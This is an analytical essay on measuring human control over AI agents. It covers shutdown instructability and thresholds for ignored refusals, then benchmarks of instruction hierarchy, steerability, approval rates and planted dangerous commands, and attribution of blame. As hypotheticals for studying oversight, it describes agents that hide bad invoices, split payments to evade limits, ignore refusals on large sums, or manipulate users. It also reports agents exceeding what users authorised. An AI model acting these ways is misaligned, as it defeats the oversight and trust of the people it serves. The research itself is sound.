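Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a guarantee for the simplest kind of instruction, a request to shut down. In their notation, *H* = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, *S* = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created shut down, and *U* is how good the outcome is for the person, with zero as neutral. They define three conditions:

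- The system is obedient if setting the request to "shut down" always leads to shutdown: $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- The system is cautious if shutting it down would do no harm on average: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.
- The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe (*o*), continuing has a worse expected outcome: $\mathbb{E}[U \mid o] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o] \Rightarrow H = 0$.

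A system is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system benefits the person, meaning that the expected value of *U* is at least zero. Whenever the person can see that stopping would be better, they ask the system to stop and it does. The expected outcome is therefore at least as good as shutdown, which is at least neutral because the system is cautious.

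Suppose that shutting down, for the accounts agent, means waiting. The guarantee fails if the agent ignores refusals, if it hides bad invoices in a batch marked "routine" so that the manager misses them, or if waiting would bankrupt the supplier. Caution also addresses a tactic that no test of the approval field would detect, in which the agent obeys every refusal but arranges the company's finances so that stopping it is always worse than letting it continue. A vigilant manager would then have no reason to refuse.

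The guarantee applies only on average. Suppose that one request in a hundred is an undetectable fraud costing £1,000, and each honest payment earns a £20 discount. Approving a request gains the company £9.80 on average, so a vigilant manager may approve every request, including the frauds.

Obedience concerns only what the agent does if the person requests shutdown. It does not measure how much influence the person has, or even whether the agent's behaviour depends on what she says. An agent that waits whatever the manager says is perfectly obedient. If waiting is harmless, this agent is also shutdown instructable and safe, but the manager has 0 bits of influence over it, so the safety guarantee does not ensure that anyone controls the system. (Carey and Everitt exclude indiscriminate shutdown in one of their later theorems.) Conversely, an agent that ignores one refusal in a hundred is disobedient,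 although the manager has 0.96 bits of influence over it.

Their account of control comes closer to Lewis's approach when they consider what would happen if the person changed their mind. They call a system "non-obstructive", an idea they take from Alexander Turner, if it would do at least as well as shutdown under each of a set of changes in what the person wants and how they behave as a result. Like Lewis's definition, this one covers a range of alternatives, but it requires only that the result be good enough in each, so a system gets no extra credit for being able to halve a payment. It still allows a limited comparison between systems, because one may be non-obstructive under every change that another can handle and under others too.

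One of Carey and Everitt's examples resembles the contrary agent. One possible policy for a chatbot trained to keep people talking is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user says. Because the manipulation has already distorted the instruction, the chatbot still shuts down when the user would be better off without it. If it also carries on when the user wants to talk, it would get a full bit both in tests that set the user's answers and in tests that set the user's wishes, while disobeying every instruction. They find the fault by supposing that the user simply wants obedience. The policy's expected value is then −1, worse than the 0 from shutting down.

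They also prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't itself make the person less vigilant. This explains why they require obedience with probability one. If a system ever disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, some possible change in what the person wants would make that failure arbitrarily bad for them.

No one knows how to guarantee these conditions for an ordinary system. Vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could specify that completely, they could build a system to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest partial methods, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, but don't say how close to certainty is close enough.

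### How much is enough?

People often speak as if a big difference of degree were all-or-nothing, a habit Lewis calls "as commonplace as it is blameless". A court or regulator must also turn degrees into a yes or no, but has to be able to defend where it draws the line. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Sterz and colleagues read this as setting a minimum level of effectiveness.

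One option is to set a fixed minimum. Setting it in bits would be a mistake, because the contrary agent would pass. It would be better to require the agent to obey at least 99 refusals in 100. This rule is easy to understand and applies equally to every vendor, but it treats a mistaken order for paper clips like a payment that could ruin the company. Carey and Everitt in effect require certainty, which avoids that problem, but no finite number of tests can show that an agent will never disobey.

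Another option is a minimum that rises with the stakes. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that a person counts as effective if they are effective enough for the context, though they don't say how much is enough. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of £10 for each payment the manager refuses. If a wrongful payment loses the full amount *L*, and the agent ignores a proportion *ε* of refusals, then

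$$\varepsilon L \leq £10, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon \leq \frac{£10}{L}$$

As *L* grows without limit, *ε* falls to zero, which is Carey and Everitt's requirement. For ordinary invoices, the rule is less strict but can still require a lot of testing. The last column below gives the number of refusals the agent must obey without a failure for the company to be 95% confident that the agent meets the limit.

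| Invoice | Refusals the agent may ignore | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| £10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| £100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The tests must use invoices of the right size. The agent that ignores refusals only on large invoices would then fail immediately, despite its good score in bits. The company must also prevent the agent from splitting payments. If the agent turns a £100,000 invoice into a hundred invoices of £1,000 and ignores one refusal in a hundred, the average loss rises from £10 to £1,000. The limit should therefore apply to the total owed to a supplier. An average is a poor guide when one loss would put the company out of business, so some payments may need a second safeguard however well the agent does in tests.

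A third option is to compare the manager's influence with the agent's own contribution, as Lewis compares Suzy's throw with Billy's in *Causation as Influence*. This comparison may be enough to identify a cause, but it is a bad test of control. Suppose an agent acts at random most of the time, follows the manager's instruction on one invoice in fifty and follows its own plan on one in a hundred. The manager has more influence than the plan but hardly any control. With the gated agent, the plan can have more influence than the manager's answer, even though her refusal always stops a payment.

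The comparison might help to divide compensation between the manager's company and the vendor, but it shouldn't decide whether someone is responsible at all. Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, analyse the responsibility that comes from causing someone else to commit a violation, which they say captures the core of accomplice liability. On that basis, a manager who persuades an agent to pay a fraudster can be responsible for the payment even if the agent's own plans usually have more influence over its payments.

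## How far do present AI systems and their human approvers respond?

Anyone who sets a limit on ignored refusals needs to know how well current AI systems obey and how often their human supervisors refuse when they should. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. They test AI systems by giving them conflicting instructions, comparing the changes people request with the changes they get, or delivering the same words in different ways. Studies of supervisors count approvals and plant bad requests.

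### When a rule and a request conflict

Developers usually intend a language model to rank the system message, where the company deploying the model writes its standing rules, above what the user types. If the company uses that message to forbid the accounts agent from paying before the goods arrive, and the manager types "Pay it now", the company is in the major's position and the manager is in the sergeant's. A model that scores well on tests of such conflicts therefore gives the person typing less influence over anything the company's rules cover.

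*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system message and a user's request, running each conflict five times per configuration. For example, the system message forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average, the models followed the system's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

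This score estimates how often a model obeys the higher-ranking instruction, which is the rate that matters for a limit on ignored refusals. It doesn't measure the rule's influence in bits, which would also require trials with a different rule or no rule. In their control trials, McCauley and colleagues kept the rule and made the user's request compatible with it. A model that offers two examples without using the word might have done the same if there were no rule, so some of the 84.6% may not be due to the rule.

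Models followed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. This is worrying for a company that wants to tell its agent to stop all payments. However, GPT 5.4 followed every restriction on which tools it could use.

McCauley and colleagues found that models complied more often when a rule also told them to ignore attempts to override it. Average compliance rose from 78.3% with a plain statement of each rule to 93.2% with the firmer version, which GPT 5.4 obeyed in all five runs of all 99 scenarios. Those 495 passes exceed the roughly 300 independent tests needed to show that an agent ignores at most one refusal in a hundred, but five runs of one scenario are not independent, and banning a word is very different from banning a payment. A third version of the rules also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, and the average fell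 to 85.0%. The model had to satisfy both requirements to pass, so the fall doesn't show that it broke the original rule more often.

### Does the rank come from the role or the position?

A company's rule usually comes before a user's request, arrives in the system message and reads like a policy. To separate the effects of these differences, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of each instruction the same and changed only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios and collected almost 1.9 million replies. In one scenario, instructions from five sources each require a different naming style for data fields, so a reply can follow only one.

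When a conflicting line came after the company's line, the Qwen 3 models followed the company's line 6% to 17% of the time, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models followed it 12% to 42% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above user messages, which may explain the difference, but the model families also differ in other ways.

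These win rates allow a rough estimate of influence in bits. Suppose a model always complies when both lines contain the same instruction, and otherwise picks one at random, with the experiment's win rates as the probabilities. A tester holds one line fixed and switches the other between two options, using each equally often.

| Model | How often the company's line wins | Influence of the company's line | Influence of the later line |
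|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 0.56 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Qwen3-14B, answering without reasoning first | 6% | 0.03 bits | 0.83 bits |

With Qwen3-14B, the sergeant could overrule the major just by speaking after him. The win rates exclude replies that followed neither line, so they overstate how often gpt-oss-120b followed the company's line. It did so in only 51% of all usable replies.

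Models do better when told the ranking. Laddha and colleagues put a priority number on each line and told the model that lower numbers take priority. Among replies that followed one of the lines, Qwen3.5-122B followed the ranking 76% of the time when it answered immediately and 95% when it reasoned first. But none of the 14 models kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of all usable replies.

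A manager would also rarely learn that the agent had dropped an instruction. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side mentioned the conflict or hedged. She might therefore think the agent had followed all its rules, and so lack the knowledge of the system that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for oversight.

Some models reverse the official ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models tested, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others responded no differently to the two channels. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user, yet the researchers could tell from its internal activity whether it would follow the user or the system message. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. Because they intervened inside the model, this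 is good evidence that the activity affects the outcome, but they tried it on only one model and four conflicts. The conflicts also concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, so the results may tell us little about payments.

### Changes that should make no difference

An agent that halves a payment because of a full stop is responding to something the manager never meant to matter. Laddha and colleagues measured a similar unwanted influence. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the same instructions arrived in the same order but in separate messages, models followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time. For some models, splitting the message changed which instruction they usually followed.

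It is debatable whether the order of instructions should count as irrelevant. If the manager writes "Pay half" and a minute later sends "Pay in full", she has probably changed her mind, so following the later message is reasonable. A strong preference for whichever line comes first within a single message is harder to defend.

Laddha and colleagues also moved the company's rule, along with its label, from the system message to a user message. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model then followed the rule more often, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause may be the rule's position relative to the descriptions of available tools, which the three model families' chat formats put next to the system message. The effect did not appear in formatting tasks, which offered no task tools. Whatever the cause, a company can change how well its agent obeys a rule by moving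 the rule without rewording it.

Most of the instructions were single lines of English that an AI system wrote for the experiment. Companies often use models that run on the developer's servers, with extra instructions and processing that customers can't see. These models may respond differently.

### How close is the result to the request?

A conflict test records which instruction the agent followed. With many requests, the agent can also do too much or too little of what the person asked, or change something else. If the manager says "Pay half", the agent might pay 60%, or pay exactly half but from the wrong account.

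Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so that every text is a point in a space with four dimensions. Let **z**₀ be the original text, **z**\* the text the user wants and **ẑ** the text the model produces. The total error is the distance from **ẑ** to **z**\*, and it has two parts:

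$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to it}}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}$$

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read, with no change in formality. The model makes it 0.2 harder to read and 0.2 more formal. The increase in difficulty is a third less than requested, so miscalibration is 0.33. The text has moved a total distance of about 0.28. Dividing the 0.2 movement at right angles to the request by this total gives a side-effect score of 0.71.

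This is close to the best typical result in the main experiment, which used 2,048 requests. The median side-effect score for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.718, so its rewrites typically moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. If a user asks for three changes and gets them in the wrong proportions, that also counts as a side effect. Larger models were better at making a change of the right size but produced almost as many side effects as smaller ones. When asked to make a text harder, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well, and it had more trouble making a text harder but less formal than increasing both.

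Chang and colleagues' scores estimate a graded version of how often an agent does what the manager asked. As with the contrary agent, measuring influence in bits would not capture much of this, because an agent that always paid ten percentage points more than the manager asked wouldn't reduce her influence by that measure.

The researchers also trained a small Llama model to reduce the total error. In a simpler experiment with only difficulty and formality, its average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, but its side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. In 13% of cases, the untrained model had returned the original text unchanged despite the request, which partly explains its low side-effect score.

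The newest models in these experiments included GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, so the numbers are better evidence of how steerability can fail than of how often it fails now. More recently, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that methods for steering a model's language and personality work less well as the desired behaviour becomes more tightly specified. In Woodward's terms, these methods offer less specificity than a long list of possible requests suggests. The tests used single requests, without tools or extended conversation.

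*RealControlBench* (2026) covers more practical tasks, including tool use. Some of the methods it compares steer a model by changing its internal activity rather than its instructions. On the three models tested, these methods improved some behaviours but sometimes made the model less accurate or worse at later steps. No method was consistently best, and telling the model what to do remained a strong alternative. The benchmark's scores, too, measure how well the result fits the request and what else changes, not how many different results a person can bring about.

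### How often do people refuse?

The best recent data on approvals comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks for permission before editing files or running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may have improved or the mix of requests may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that users became less careful.

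Users are much more willing to reject a plan than a permission request, and they turn down 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. If we assume that the agent always obeys, the users' influence on the variation that actually occurred equals the entropy of their answers, which is 0.19 bits for a permission request and 0.96 bits for a plan. These are upper estimates because they pool everyone's answers. If some users approve everything and others refuse often, the average for individual users will be lower.

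In both cases, a working "no" button gives a user up to 1 bit of potential influence. The gap between 0.19 and 0.96 could mean that people read plans more carefully, or that plans need changing more often. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, though it suspects many users approve them by reflex.

Approval rates also leave out every action the agent could take without asking. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users who approve every command in advance give up the chance to refuse any of them, though approving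 only a harmless type of command may be a sensible decision about many later actions.

Approval rates don't show who came up with the actions, either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per user message on average.

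These percentages estimate how much of the directing people do and how much they leave to the agent. They count trivial and disastrous decisions equally, and they don't show what would have happened if the user had decided differently. A person who makes a small share of the decisions can still direct the agent well. Experts' messages set off about twelve actions each, compared with five for novices, yet experts' sessions succeeded more often.

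Leaving the details to the agent can still go badly wrong. In an example adapted from Anthropic's record of incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer system and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The user's message clearly influenced the agent, but the user hadn't chosen which job to delete, and it could have belonged to someone else.

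### A dangerous command among the routine ones

A careful reviewer of an excellent agent and a reviewer who approves everything without checking can have similar approval rates, but planting a flaw can reveal the difference. Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it.

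The result estimates how strongly a flaw in the request affects the person's answer. If half of the requests were dangerous and testers approved every safe one, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean an effect of 0.07 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who caught every flaw.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may reflect who got that far, since people who rush through requests may reach the fiftieth more often.

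There are reasons to doubt that users would do this badly in their own work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that has a second AI system, rather than the user, review the agent's commands. That system blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But the testers caught only 13.6%, and even users who caught three times as many would approve most of them.

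The automatic reviewer can prevent harm without giving the user any more influence over the agent. But in Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

None of these studies covers the full sequence in which an agent makes a flawed request, a person answers it, and the agent acts on the answer. In the planted-command experiment, approving the request never ran the dangerous command, so the experiment couldn't test whether a refusal would have stopped it. The conflict tests measure obedience, but the instructions come from a script rather than a person who has noticed a problem. In Douer and Meyer's study, the inspectors' decisions did determine what happened to each item, but the items were rectangles on a screen, not an agent's proposals.

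Multiplying the 13.6% of dangerous requests that people catch by the 98% of refusals that an agent obeys gives about 13%, but this may not be the share that people actually stop. The agent may disobey most often in the cases people catch, just as the accounts agent might ignore refusals only on the large invoices that the manager reads. The two rates also come from different people, tasks and systems.

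Anthropic measured outcomes more directly, using sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This shows that harmful actions occurred despite manual approval, but not whether users approved those actions or tried to stop them. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

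### Whom do people call the cause?

When something goes wrong, a court may have to decide whether the person or the AI caused it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how ordinary people make that judgement. British and American participants read stories in which one party gives an instruction and the other hacks into bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses. Either a person instructed an AI or an AI instructed a person.

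| What the party did | Average rating if human | Average rating if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 56 |
| Hacked the banks as instructed | 84 | 62 |
| Told the other only to make money | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack the banks and did so | 93 | 80 |

In every role, participants rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. When the instruction specified the hacking, they rated the human higher than the AI whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they gave the higher rating to whichever party chose to hack the banks.

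Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. In the story where a person ordered an AI to hack the banks, the average estimates were 24 for the person and 22 for the AI, not a statistically significant difference, but the person's causal rating was 20 points higher than the AI's. Participants were therefore not simply applying the without-approval test when they judged who caused the losses.

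Participants may have been responding partly to their beliefs about influence. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to depart from its instructions than a human would be. If an AI will do whatever a person says, and a person can refuse what an AI says, the human instructor does have more influence than the AI instructor. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants how the party that did the hacking would have responded to other instructions and seeing whether the ratings change.

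Other results are harder to explain in terms of influence. In one experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but the user's average rating fell from 51 to 25, even though describing an AI in more detail doesn't reduce the user's influence over it. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's rating, while the AI's rating hardly changed.

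These ratings estimate how people assign actual causation and blame, which matters for legal liability because courts often rely on common sense about causes. They can't measure how much control anyone had, because the participants read only a short story and couldn't see what a different instruction would have done.
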